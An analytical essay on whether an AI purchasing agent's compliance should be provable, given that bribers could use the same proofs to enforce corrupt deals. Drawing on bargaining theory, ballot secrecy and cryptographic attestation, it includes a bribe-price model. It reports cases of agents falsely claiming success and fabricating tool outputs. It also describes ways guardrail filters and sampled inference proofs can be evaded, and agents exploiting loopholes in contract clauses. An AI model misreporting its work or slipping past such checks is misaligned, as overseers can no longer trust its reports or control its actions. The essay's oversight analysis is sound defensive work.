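# When to make an AI agent's compliance provable, given that bribers can use the same proof

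## Provable compliance and why a briber wants it

Provable compliance is the ability of an AI agent to show that it did what its client asked, with evidence that neither the agent nor the company running it could have forged. An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own steps, such as reading messages, querying databases, filling in forms and spending money. The client will want to check afterwards how the agent did the task. But evidence that convinces the client may also convince a briber who paid for the agent to do something else. Economists and political scientists have long studied this problem in the bribery of officials and the buying of votes. No published work appears to have worked it out for AI agents, so conclusions about them have to be inferred from bargaining theory, the economics of corruption, election practice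 and cryptography.

### A purchasing agent and the people around it

A hospital group might buy its infusion pumps, gloves and sutures through an AI purchasing agent that collects offers, compares them on price, quality and delivery, and places the order. Such an agent has more autonomy than at least one product now offered to hospitals. In Genesis Automation Healthcare's *Following Its AHRMM26 Debut, Genesis Opens Agentic AI Design Partner Program* (2026), the company's president describes a supply-chain agent that recommends, simulates and alerts, but does not act unless a healthcare professional takes up its recommendation. A bribe could influence a recommendation too, but the problem is easier to see when the agent places the order itself.

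The hospital group is the *principal*, the person or body that the agent legitimately serves. The *operator* is whoever runs the agent and can change its instructions, code or keys. Here it is an outside contractor. A supplier with more expensive pumps than its rivals offers the contractor money in exchange for the next large order. This makes the supplier a *buyer* (or briber), meaning an outsider who offers payment for a deviation from the principal's instructions. If the supplier had instead threatened to leak files stolen from the contractor unless it got the order, it would be a *coercer*. The offer of money fits the definition of corruption in the Council of Europe's *Civil Law Convention on Corruption* (1999), which covers any undue advantage that distorts the recipient's proper performance of a duty.

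After placing the order, the agent can give a *report*, an account of what it did, which is easy to fabricate. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful agents, defines one way a report can be false. It assigns one score of 1 or 0 for whether the agent's actions completed the task, and another for whether the agent claimed in its final report that they did. The report is unfaithful when the execution score is lower than the report score, meaning the agent failed but claimed success. An agent that fails and admits it counts as faithful.

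Agents make false reports of this kind even without a bribe. In one test in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota while cleaning up a Gmail account, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another, GLM 5.3 FlashX met authentication and API errors while handling an Amazon return, made up tool outputs and return identifiers, and claimed success. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, classifies 679 cases (10.3%) as agents misrepresenting what they had done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a count by Tang and colleagues in which inaccurate self-reports make up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in 20,574 coding-agent sessions. Both percentages are shares of problem cases, so they don't measure how often an ordinary report is false. But since agents can produce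 detailed false reports when nobody has asked them to lie, an operator who wants one should find it at least as easy to get.

A log file on the contractor's own server may look more solid than a statement from the agent, but it is still a report because the contractor can edit it. A *proof* is evidence of conduct that neither the agent nor its operator can forge. If the hospital group's bank sends its own signed record of a payment, that record proves the payment was made but doesn't show why the agent chose that supplier.

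A *transferable proof* is one that convinces anyone who sees it, including people it wasn't made for. The bank's signed record is transferable. A hospital officer who sits beside the system and watches the purchase may be just as convinced, but she can offer a stranger only her word that it happened.

### The buyer's problem

Suppose the supplier and the contractor agree on a bribe. The money and the order will not change hands at the same time, so one of them has to act first. *Corrupt Relational Contracting* (Lambsdorff and Teksoz, 2002) treats this time lag as a basic source of uncertainty in corrupt deals. If the supplier pays first, the contractor can keep the money and leave the agent's instructions unchanged. If the supplier promises to pay later, the contractor risks exposure and may never see the money. Paying part of the bribe in advance only shifts the risk, because it protects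 the contractor if the supplier backs out but also gives the contractor a reason to keep the advance and do nothing more.

Even a willing contractor may be unable to deliver. Lambsdorff and Teksoz repeat a story about a high official in New Delhi who told a friend that he could stop a file immediately but was not sure he could speed one up, because too many other people could veto it. A contractor is in much the same position at a hospital group where a clinical committee can reject the agent's choice.

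In a lawful sale, the disappointed party could sue. Article 8 of the Council of Europe's convention removes that option for bribes by requiring each state that joins it to treat any contract providing for corruption as null and void. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) observed that the "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden, is the power to make a promise, because nobody will rely on a party they cannot hold to its word. The contractor may sincerely want to sell the order to the supplier and still have no way to bind itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) noted that outlaws, like nations, make agreements without a higher authority that could enforce them.

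Schelling noted that someone who buys a vote in a secret election has no reliable way to see whether the voter kept the bargain, and may have to pay according to who wins. Since many things besides that vote decide the election, the buyer is then paying largely for luck.

The supplier in the hospital example is somewhat better placed, since it will notice whether an order arrives, but it won't know why. The agent might have chosen those pumps on their merits, in which case the contractor collects a bribe for doing nothing. If the order goes elsewhere, the contractor can say that it changed the instructions and the committee overruled the agent. Payment by result still works tolerably for one large order, but it works badly for small favours the supplier can't see, such as marking down a rival's offer or ignoring complaints about a faulty batch.

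The supplier could ask for evidence, and the contractor might send a copy of the altered instructions, a log of how the agent ranked the offers, and a statement from the agent that it had favoured the supplier. But the contractor could fake all of these without touching the live system. A supplier who understands this will offer a smaller bribe or none. The supplier's distrust of the contractor therefore gives the hospital group some protection without any effort on its part.

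Lambsdorff (2007) argues that the opportunism of criminal partners and the danger of becoming known as unreliable influence corrupt actors more than penalties do. His later *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement* describes two ways for a government to deter bribery. The government can raise penalties and the risk of detection, perhaps with leniency for those who report themselves, or it can make bribe agreements harder to enforce, which increases the risk that the partners cheat each other. In his model, each is a local optimum, meaning the best among similar policies. If he is right, anything that makes bribe agreements easier to enforce removes a safeguard, even if penalties don't change.

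Corrupt partners can still make deals when they distrust each other. Lambsdorff and Teksoz mainly argue that such partners find substitutes for the courts in repeated dealing, reputation, friendship, valuables held as a pledge and, above all, lawful business that either side can threaten to break off. In one of their cases, friendship helped start a deal but did not ensure that both sides kept it. A bank director in Potsdam wanted a building site that belonged to the city, and his tennis partner was the city official in charge of construction. The director got his permit early, and the city preferred his bank to a competitor. In return, the bank gave the official an option to buy a mansion well below the market price, but the director's superiors declared the option void after the official had already delivered. Years later, friends of the official accused the director of demanding personal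 payments for loans, and he responded by disclosing the old arrangement. The director went to prison for 30 months, and the official lost his post.

By analogy, a supplier can more easily trust a contractor with a bribe if the contractor already sells it lawful services than if the two are strangers. Proof should therefore add more to a deal between parties who have never met than to one between old partners.

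Suppose the contractor now has a transferable proof of which instructions the agent followed and which order it placed. The supplier can promise to pay only after seeing the proof, so the contractor can no longer collect for doing nothing. The contractor still has to worry about whether the supplier will pay, but because the proof convinces third parties, a middleman could hold the money and release it when the proof arrives. Lambsdorff and Teksoz explain that, in contracts generally, two partners may both know what happened and still be unable to settle a dispute because neither can demonstrate it to an outsider. A transferable proof removes that obstacle for the hospital group and its auditors, and it may also remove it for the supplier and the middleman.

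### The secret ballot and the time lock

The secret ballot is the best-known case of a society deliberately taking such a proof away. Schelling's 1956 essay mentions it in a footnote to a discussion of how a person can forestall a threat. He suggests that the best defence is to have acted already, or to be irrevocably committed, before the threat arrives. For example, a police officer cannot erase a numbered traffic ticket, so a driver gains nothing by threatening him once he has written down the licence number. Similarly, some trucks carry a sign warning that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. Schelling writes that the time lock on a bank vault "serves much the same purpose", as does the mandatory secret ballot.

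The comparison is slightly inexact. A time lock leaves the clerk unable to open the vault, so a robber who threatens the clerk is demanding something impossible. A voter with a secret ballot can still vote as the briber wishes, but cannot prove it afterwards. Schelling drew this distinction in a later footnote to the same essay, saying that being unable to make an enforceable promise may protect a person from extortion, as may being unable to do what the other side demands. He adds that the secret ballot is a nuisance to the voter who would like to sell their vote and a protection to the one who fears coercion.

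Schelling's fuller passage, in the opening chapter of the 1960 book, describes the mandatory secret ballot as a scheme to deny voters any means of proving how they voted. A voter "stripped of his power to prove how he voted", he argues, can no longer be intimidated, because both the voter and the would-be intimidator know that any punishment would have no connection with the actual vote. This passage is about threats, and the remarks about sold votes are in the earlier essay, but the same reasoning applies to bribes, because a payment would have no connection with the vote either.

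Ballot secrecy has to be mandatory to protect voters. If voters could waive it, a vote buyer could make waiving it a condition of payment, and an employer or landlord could demand the same. A voter who insisted on privacy would then look suspicious. When secrecy is mandatory, she can't prove how she voted, so nobody can fairly blame her for not doing so.

European electoral standards follow the same logic. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, describes secrecy as an obligation as well as a right in its *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe*. The report asks officials to forbid voters from showing their marked ballots, partly because open voting can be a sign of vote buying. Under the Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, voters remain free to express their views outside the polling station, but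 a state may punish a voter who photographs the ballot paper in the booth and shows the picture to others. A state can therefore prohibit voters from producing a transferable proof of their vote while leaving them free to report it.

With an AI agent, it is therefore not enough for the hospital group never to ask for proofs. If the contractor can switch on a proof facility whenever it likes, the supplier can pay or pressure the contractor to do so. The hospital group would have the protection that a secret ballot gives a voter only if the contractor had no way to enable proofs.

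### A principal with a right to look

The analogy with voting fails because the hospital group has every right to ask how the purchasing agent spends the group's money on its behalf. Nobody has a legitimate claim to learn how a particular citizen voted, so a democracy loses little by destroying the evidence. Elected legislators are in a similar position to the agent. They usually vote in the open because their constituents are entitled to judge them, but lobbyists can read the same record.

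Under Article 8 of the Council of Europe's convention, a briber cannot enforce a corrupt deal in court and so cannot rely on it. Article 10 requires auditors to confirm that a company's annual accounts give a true and fair view of its finances. Its stated aim is to prevent corruption, and it gives the people whom the deal would injure a better chance of finding out. These provisions rarely conflict, because company accounts rarely show a briber whether a particular favour was done. A detailed, unforgeable record of a single purchase might show the briber that, while also helping the injured people discover the deal.

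Taking all proof away from the agent would leave the hospital group with reports, which are easy to fabricate, and with *ordinary detection*, which means finding deviations through logs, audits, outcomes and complaints, with some chance of error and no unforgeable proof. The group would give up better evidence to keep it from the supplier. Whether that is a good trade depends on the deployment, and four questions help decide it. How many outsiders would want to buy a deviation? How much could they pay, compared with what the principal can offer or withhold? Could any of them make a credible threat, and would carrying it out depend on seeing whether the agent had complied? Does ordinary detection already catch enough deviations that proof would add little?

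## What an AI agent can prove about its conduct

There are three main ways to produce evidence of an AI agent's conduct. Protected hardware can sign a statement about which program it ran, the operator can attach a mathematical proof that a particular model computed a particular output, or someone else can rerun the computation and compare the results. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, compares these methods by whom the checker has to trust. A checker who relies on signed statements has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, while a mathematical proof requires trusting nobody, provided the cryptography is sound. When re-execution is used to settle disputes, the checker relies on at least one honest party to rerun the work and object in time.

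### Attestation by protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Some of these environments can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement about which program they ran. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short value that changes if the code changes. This hash is called the measurement. After running, the program computes a second hash over its input and output. The hardware puts both hashes in a document and signs it with a key that the operator cannot access.

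To check the document, a reader first verifies the signature against the platform's published certificate. She then compares the measurement with the value she expects, which she can compute herself if the source code is public. Finally, she hashes the input and output she has to confirm that the document refers to them.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a guardrail, a filter that inspects an agent's answers or tool calls and restricts the unsafe ones. It aims to let a developer keep the agent private while showing users that the guardrail ran. A public wrapper program containing the guardrail goes into the protected environment, where the hardware measures it. The developer's agent then enters as a secret input, and everything it receives or sends passes through the wrapper.

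The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and talks to people on messaging platforms, and ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tried to cheat by changing a line of the guardrail (10 attempts), a byte of the signed document (100) or the response shown to the user (100). Verification caught every attempt. Running inside the enclave slowed the guardrail and the agent's responses by 25% to 38%. Producing the attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. The machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, which is 18.5 times as much but still very little compared with the price of a hospital's infusion pumps.

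Jin and colleagues warn that proof that a guardrail ran is not proof of safety. In their tests, the content filter caught only 54% of the unsafe material. Its code is public, so a malicious developer can look for wording that gets past it. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the filter. The language model ran outside the enclave, behind an outside company's interface, so users still had to decide whether to trust that company as well as Amazon. Xia and colleagues add that researchers have broken protected hardware through side-channel attacks on Intel's SGX, and that a compromised attestation system would undermine every agent that relies on it.

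The hospital group would have a more basic problem with this design, because the measurement doesn't cover the developer's agent. The contractor could add "prefer this supplier" to the agent's private instructions and every attestation would still verify. To detect this, the hospital group would have to insist on a measurement that includes the instructions. Anyone can check the platform's signature, so such an attestation would be a transferable proof. The contractor could use it to show the hospital group that the agent ran on the agreed instructions, or to show the supplier that it ran on the altered ones.

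### Proofs of the computation itself

A cryptographic proof of inference (the computation by which a model turns a prompt into a response) does not depend on trusted hardware. In *Sable*, a recent system (Solberg, 2026), the operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a hash that prevents anyone from swapping the model later. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose results vary slightly with the software and the order of additions. Sable instead uses integer arithmetic, in which every rounding and word choice has exactly one correct result. The prover then commits to all the intermediate values and uses randomised checks to show that they satisfy the equations that define the model.

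On a single graphics processor, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's computation of 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Across the models and lengths that Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Progress has been fast. The system that the survey by Xia and colleagues still describes as the most capable needed almost 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model.

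However, an agent calls its model many times. Sable needs 398 seconds for a sequence of 16,384 tokens, so proving a purchase that took fifty calls of that length would take about five and a half hours and cost roughly $14. A hospital group could easily afford that for a large order of pumps, but probably not for every box of gloves.

Sable's proofs reveal some information about the computation. Solberg estimates that they would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and so recommends Sable for open models and for auditors. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by convincing the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, produces such proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, and FlashProve does not check random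 sampling. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on outsourced inference that shares the model's name, puts the time to produce such a proof at 58.8 seconds on a high-end processor for one token after a 1,024-token prompt, plus about 21 seconds to verify it.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking only a random sample of the computation, which takes less work than checking all of it. The aim is to catch providers that save money by secretly running a smaller model, and sampling suits this because the substitution affects the whole response. But under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass, and a bribed contractor might need to change only the few tokens that name the supplier.

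Even a complete proof doesn't establish that the computation had anything to do with the order. Song points out that such a proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of a computation, not which machine did what. The contractor could therefore run the agreed instructions for the auditor and different ones for the live purchase. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) similarly distinguish between evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a policy permits its request, and evidence of what it then executed. They treat the gap between authorised and executed actions as an open problem. The hospital group could narrow the gap by having its ordering system reject any order without a proof tied to that order.

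### Running it again

Re-execution is conceptually the simplest method. A checker repeats the computation with the same model, inputs and random seed, then compares the results. This takes about as much computation as the original run, rather than 41 to 50 times as much. But the checker needs the weights, the full context and the seed, and Song notes that customers of a closed model never have them. Ordinary inference also doesn't repeat exactly, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Checkers must therefore accept approximate matches or require a deterministic version of the model.

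Agents add a further difficulty, because a supplier's quote may have changed since the purchase. The checker has to replay the responses the agent originally received, and a contractor that keeps the only recording can edit it. Signed quotes from the suppliers would solve this part of the problem.

Some blockchain systems rerun a computation only when someone disputes it. The result stands unless a challenger shows within a set period that it was wrong. Xia and colleagues cite a demonstration of this approach with a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary PCs. The approach saves computation, but nobody can treat a result as final until the period ends.

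Proof by re-execution is also harder to pass on than a signed attestation. It convinces the auditor who reran the purchase, but the supplier would have to obtain the same materials and repeat the work, or take the auditor's word.

### Checking each action before it runs

The evidence discussed so far concerns past computations. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to stop forbidden actions before they happen. Two parties write their agreement in a formal language, with clauses that must hold at every moment and a goal that completes the contract. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, whose software both parties verify by attestation before they sign. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call cannot break a clause. A small program checks the proof, and the call runs only if the proof is valid.

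Let *s* be the state that the contract tracks, such as money spent and documents sent, and let *C(s)* mean that the clauses hold in *s*. Each tool comes with a model of every state *s′* that could arise while it runs. To get a call approved, the agent must prove that, for every state *s* that fits what it can see and satisfies *C*, every possible *s′* also satisfies *C*. The agent therefore can't assume that the facts hidden from it are favourable.

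In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a model and prompt that both sides chose beforehand. One hotel, the Belvedere, pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book it, but it can't produce a valid proof because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, asks again and gets the same recorded 5, then books a different hotel with an 8. The Airlock holds 300 euros of the family's money in escrow. When the agent claims the money too early, the claim fails. Once the rooms and the visa are confirmed, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

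Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold even if the agent is malicious. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models cover everything the tools can do, that the recorded state matches the world, and that the agent cannot bypass the Airlock. Protecting the family also requires that the clauses capture what the family wants.

Nothing in the mechanism seems to prevent a briber from using the same escrow. The paper's definition of a contract includes possible states, clauses, tools, a view for the agent, and rules for starting and stopping, but no test of whether the parties are entitled to make the deal. The supplier could deposit 20,000 euros, to be released if the hospital group orders at least 200 of the supplier's pumps by 30 June and refunded otherwise. The middleman holding the bribe would be software that anyone may host.

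The supplier would still need a goal that it can state precisely and that the Airlock can check. For the pumps, a signed order from the hospital group would be enough. A smaller favour, such as marking down a rival's offer, would be harder to prove because the evidence is in the hospital group's systems. But if the purchasing agent worked under a proof-carrying contract with the hospital group, its Airlock would keep a log of accepted calls and their proofs that both parties can read. The agent could then try to use that log to collect the bribe.

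Ciliberto and colleagues treat a side payment as a temptation that the clauses should overcome. In their travel example, the hotel offers a commission but does not fund an escrow of its own. The briber's escrow is an inference from how the mechanism works, not something they propose.

### What a valid proof leaves out

The *coverage* of a proof of compliance is the set of deviations it rules out. A deviation is any action that the principal would not accept if it knew all the facts. The proof rules out only those deviations that are inconsistent with the statement proved, so an agent can deviate in a way that is consistent with the statement and still present a valid proof.

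Many useful statements about the purchasing agent are fairly easy to prove, such as that a particular version of the program ran, or that the order stayed under its spending limit, went to an approved supplier and was placed after at least three offers. Each concerns a definite event that a checkpoint can record.

It is much harder to prove that nothing happened through another channel. Proof-carrying contracts handle this by isolating the agent so that it can act only through the Airlock. If the hospital group also keeps its ordering credentials in the Airlock, nobody can use them to place an order by another route. But a contractor's employee who has seen the rival offers could read them to the supplier over the phone, and no record of the agent's actions would rule that out.

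A proof that an action was permitted also doesn't show that the agent chose it for the right reason. In the travel example, the Airlock stops the Belvedere booking because of the hotel's rating, not the commission. If the hotel had scored a 7, the agent could have booked it within the budget and the agency could have kept the commission. Ciliberto and colleagues regard the agent's freedom to take any action within the clauses as an advantage, since nobody has to foresee every good plan. They acknowledge that an agent optimising within the clauses will exploit differences between the clauses and what the parties intended.

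Suppose the hospital group sets a limit of 400,000 euros for its pumps, requires delivery within six weeks, and tells the agent to weigh price, quality and delivery. A rival offers suitable pumps for 372,000 euros. The bribing supplier offers pumps of about the same quality for 391,000 euros and promises to deliver a few days sooner. Both offers are admissible. If the contractor steers the order to the briber, the hospital group overpays by 19,000 euros. The proof is still valid because the order satisfies every clause, so the deviation falls outside the proof's coverage.

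The hospital group could require the agent to choose the cheapest admissible offer. That would cover this deviation, but the group could no longer pay more for a pump that its nurses find safer. The contractor could also steer the purchase earlier, by choosing which suppliers to invite or by wording the specification to suit one of them.

Another option is to leave the judgement to the model and prove the whole computation, with the instructions fixed in advance and a random seed that the contractor can't choose. This would rule out secretly altered instructions. If the ordering system accepted only one run per purchase, it would also stop the contractor from rerunning the agent until it picked the supplier the contractor wanted. The documents the agent reads would remain a weak point, since Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tool results from what such a proof protects. The instructions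 would also be a weak point if the contractor helped write them. For example, the contractor could add a preference for suppliers with a local service depot, which looks reasonable even if only the briber has one, and the proof would correctly confirm that the agent had followed it.

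## When proof lowers the price of a bribe and when it raises it

A contractor who takes a bribe risks being caught by the hospital group. Proof of compliance can increase that risk, so the contractor will want more money. But proof can also show the supplier that the contractor kept its side of the deal, so the supplier can pay less. A small illustrative model, built on standard incentive theory, allows a comparison of the two effects. Its numbers are invented because nobody appears to have measured them for AI agents.

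### The price without proof

Suppose the supplier promises to pay an amount *b* only if some agreed evidence of the favour appears. If the contractor steers the agent towards the supplier, the evidence appears with probability *h*. If the contractor only pretends to, the evidence may still appear, with a lower probability *f*. In the pump example, the evidence could be the order itself. The clinical committee overrules the agent one time in ten, so a contractor who steers the agent gets the order through 90% of the time, and *h* is 0.9. The supplier's pumps are decent and would have won 60% of the time anyway, so *f* is 0.6.

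Let *c* be what steering costs the contractor. The contractor can expect *hb* − *c* from steering and *fb* from pretending. Steering is at least as good when

*b* ≥ *c* / (*h* − *f*).

If the contractor does steer, the supplier ends up paying with probability *h*. The *price of a deviation*, meaning the least a buyer must expect to pay for the deviation to be delivered, is therefore

price = *hc* / (*h* − *f*).

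The formula comes from Laffont and Martimort's textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001), where it describes an employer who cannot see whether a worker makes an effort and can only pay a bonus when output is high. A worker with no assets can't pay a fine when output is low, so the bonus must provide the whole incentive, and the worker earns more than the effort cost. Applying this to bribes is an inference, but the supplier is in much the same position as the employer. With the numbers above, the price is three times *c*, and two thirds of it goes to persuading the contractor not to cheat.

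As *f* approaches *h*, the price grows without limit. When they are equal, no deal is possible, as when a supplier has only the contractor's own logs as evidence.

Some evidence suggests that people bribe less when they doubt that the official will deliver. Lambsdorff used a 2009 survey of about 70,000 households in 66 countries. Among households that were certain a bribed official would deliver, 28% had paid a bribe in the past year, compared with 13% of those that were uncertain. He cautions against treating this link as causal, and people who bribe often may simply know better whom to pay.

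The simplest assumption is that the cost *c* consists of the expected punishment, though it could also include effort or a bad conscience. In Lambsdorff's model of bribery, an official accepts a bribe if it exceeds the chance of detection times the fine. Similarly, let *c* = *dF*, where *d* is the chance that the hospital group detects the deviation by ordinary means and *F* is what the contractor then loses, including fines, damages and the contract itself. If *F* is 100 and *d* is 0.6, then *c* is 60. The supplier has to promise 200 and can expect to pay 180.

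Steering raises the supplier's chance of winning the order from 0.6 to 0.9, so the bribe is worth paying only if the order would bring a profit of more than 600. If the supplier could pay the contractor just 60, a profit of more than 200 would be enough.

### What proof changes

Now suppose the agent produces a transferable proof of its instructions and its order, and the supplier can see it. The supplier can then make payment depend on the proof instead of on whether the order arrives. The evidence now appears exactly when the contractor steered the agent, so *h* is 1, *f* is 0, and the price falls to *c*. But the proof may also change *c*, depending on whether it covers the deviation.

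The first case is a deviation outside coverage, such as the clause preferring suppliers with a local service depot. The proof is valid, so the hospital group is no more likely to notice the deviation than before. The supplier, who asked for the clause, sees that the contractor has delivered. The price is therefore *dF*, or 60 in the example.

Suppose the proof covers the deviation. For example, the hospital group may require the contractor to choose the cheapest admissible offer and to prove it with every order. A contractor who steers the order to a more expensive supplier cannot provide that proof. If the hospital group treats a missing proof as a breach, detection is certain, *c* rises to *F*, and the price of the bribe is 100.

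Is 100 more than the supplier would have paid without proof? For covered acts, proof makes bribery dearer exactly when *F* is greater than *hdF* / (*h* − *f*), which simplifies to

*d* < 1 − *f*/*h*.

With *h* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.6, the dividing line is a detection chance of one third.

| Chance of ordinary detection (*d*) | Price without proof | Price with proof, act covered | Price with proof, act not covered |
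|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 100 | 60 |

In the bottom row, the hospital group already catches 60% of deviations, yet proof that makes detection certain lowers the price of a covered bribe from 180 to 100. The contractor's expected punishment rises by two thirds, but the supplier no longer has to pay three times that punishment to keep the contractor honest. At a detection chance of 0.25, the expected punishment rises fourfold, which outweighs the supplier's saving, so the price rises.

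The dividing line also depends on how well the supplier could see the favour without proof. Suppose its pumps are poor and would win only 10% of the time without help, so *f* is 0.1. The line then rises to a detection chance of 0.89. At a detection chance of 0.6, the price is 67.5 without proof and 100 when proof covers the act. For a small favour that the supplier can hardly see, *f* is close to *h*, the line is close to zero, and proof makes the favour cheaper in almost every case. This suggests that transferable proof is most dangerous for minor favours that the supplier previously had no way to check.

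These are the lowest prices that proof could produce, because they assume the supplier sees everything it needs. If only the hospital group could read the proof, the supplier would again have to judge by whether the order arrived. The covered act would then cost 300, and the uncovered one would still cost 180.

The covered price also assumes that detection is certain, which is optimistic. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent's provider promises that the agent will follow certain rules, such as paying only approved merchants. The provider deposits money and forfeits some of it if a verifier confirms a violation. If the provider does not hand over a matching record within three days of a complaint, the user collects as if the verifier had found a violation.

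On three benchmarks, the system detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% once the agents kept more structured records. These records aren't strict proof, because the design trusts the provider to install the recording software properly. With those rates in place of certainty, the price of a covered act in the example would be about 64 or 80, compared with 75 without proof if ordinary detection stands at 0.25. The original records would therefore make covered bribes slightly cheaper, while the more structured ones would make them slightly more expensive. The agents in these tests broke rules without a bribe, whereas a bribed contractor could pick the violations that the verifier tends to miss.

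The hospital group could raise *F*, but only within limits. In Lambsdorff's model, the fine cannot exceed the offender's official wealth. In the insurance system, the provider forfeits a payout fixed in advance, at most once per session for each promise. A provider could promise a larger payout, but the system had a false-positive rate of about 7%, so honest providers would sometimes forfeit it too.

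A covered act may also become impossible rather than just expensive. In the travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the Airlock rejects the Belvedere booking before it runs, so the hotel can't buy that booking at any price. The price of 100 applies when the hospital group discovers a missing proof after the order has gone through.

The supplier wants the order and probably doesn't care how the contractor arranges it. If it can get the order through a covered act that costs 100 or an uncovered one that costs 25, it will buy the uncovered one. Covering more acts therefore raises the price of the order only if those acts include the cheapest remaining way to get it.

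### Weighing the two kinds of deviation

The hospital group has to worry about more than bribes. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), an AI purchasing agent has instructions to make purchases over $1,000 only from vendors with an environmental certificate. Pressure from within the company could make compliant agents break the rule without a bribe, and could also bring disobedient agents back into line. Requiring proof that every large order went to a certified vendor would catch such violations.

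This leads to a simple decision rule. The hospital group should adopt proof if

(fall in unbribed deviations × harm from each) > (rise in bribed deviations × harm from each).

When proof makes bribes more expensive overall, the right-hand side is negative and proof is worth having on both counts. The cost of making and checking the proofs also belongs on the right-hand side, though it should be small for large orders.

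Suppose, for example, that the agent breaks a covered rule in 20 orders a year, at an average loss of 2,000 euros, and that proof would prevent all of these violations. Proof would then save 40,000 euros a year. In the earlier example, steering a pump order to the briber cost the hospital group 19,000 euros. Proof is therefore worth having if it leads to no more than two extra bribed orders of that size a year. Three would cost the group 57,000 euros, which is more than proof saves.

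The rise in bribed deviations depends on how many potential bribers have a gain between the old price and the new one, so it isn't simply proportional to the fall in price. The lower price makes no difference to whether a bribe happens if the briber would have paid the old price or still won't pay the new one. Take a supplier that would gain 90 from a deviation. At a detection chance of 0.6, it would not pay the price of 180 without proof. With proof, it would not pay 100 for a covered act but would pay 60 for an uncovered one. At a detection chance of 0.25, it would pay the price of 75 without proof. Proof then stops the bribe if every route to the favour is covered, and otherwise saves the supplier 50.

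When ordinary detection is good and the supplier cannot see much, proof lowers the price of bribes for both covered and uncovered acts, so only the reduction in unbribed deviations can justify it. When ordinary detection is poor, proof helps against covered acts, bribed or unbribed, but it still lowers the price of bribes for uncovered acts. It seems hard to generalize further without estimates of the quantities involved.

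### If the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the supplier keeps its promise to pay. A purely selfish supplier that deals with the contractor only once would keep the money after getting the favour. The contractor would expect this and refuse the deal, however good the proof, unless a middleman held the money in escrow. Transferable proof makes escrow workable, so it may turn an impossible deal into one that costs *dF*, a bigger change than the table shows. Ciliberto and colleagues recognise that credible commitments can sustain harmful coordination or make threats more credible. They suggest that certain contracts might need extra approval or disclosure before anyone can run them in an Airlock, but leave open who should decide.

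In the model, the contractor also has nothing to forfeit if the evidence fails to appear. Laffont and Martimort show that if a risk-neutral worker can post a large enough deposit, the employer pays only the cost of effort, even though the evidence is as noisy as before. In the example with a detection chance of 0.6, the contractor could hand the supplier a pledge worth 120. If the order arrives, the contractor gets the pledge back plus 80. If not, the supplier keeps the pledge. A contractor who steers the agent can expect 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 120 = 60, which just covers its expected punishment, and one who pretends can expect 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 120 = 0. The price is therefore 60 instead of 180, without any proof. A smaller pledge lowers the price proportionally less, so a pledge of 50 brings it down to 130.

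Lambsdorff heard from correspondents that officials in Kuwait give bribers signed cheques as pledges. A briber tries to cash the cheque if cheated and destroys it otherwise. But cashing it may expose the bribe and get the briber penalised. In one of Lambsdorff's numerical examples, if the authorities never detect bribes on their own, the pledge must be worth more than 2,000 for cashing it to be worthwhile. If they detect 17.5% of bribes, 1,650 is enough, because the briber has less to lose by exposing a deal that might come out anyway. So better detection, which always raises the price in the simple model, can make some bribes easier to enforce.

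If the two sides expect to deal again, a contractor who cheats the briber loses future bribes, and that prospect works like a pledge. *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) tested repeated dealing in a laboratory. One player, in the position of a firm, could transfer money to another, in the position of an official. The official then chose between giving both players 36 points and doing the firm a favour, which gave the firm 56 points and the official 30. The same pairs played 30 rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. If all players cared only about their own earnings and reasoned correctly, no money would change hands in any round. Many pairs nevertheless built up an exchange of transfers for favours, even in a version where each favour took 3 points from every other participant.

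Repeat partners should gain little from proof only if they can already see each other's conduct. In the experiment, the players learned after each round what their own pair had earned, so the firm always knew whether the official had delivered. Repetition gave both sides a reason to keep their word, but the firm also had this evidence. A supplier that buys small, invisible favours month after month lacks such evidence, and proof could provide it.

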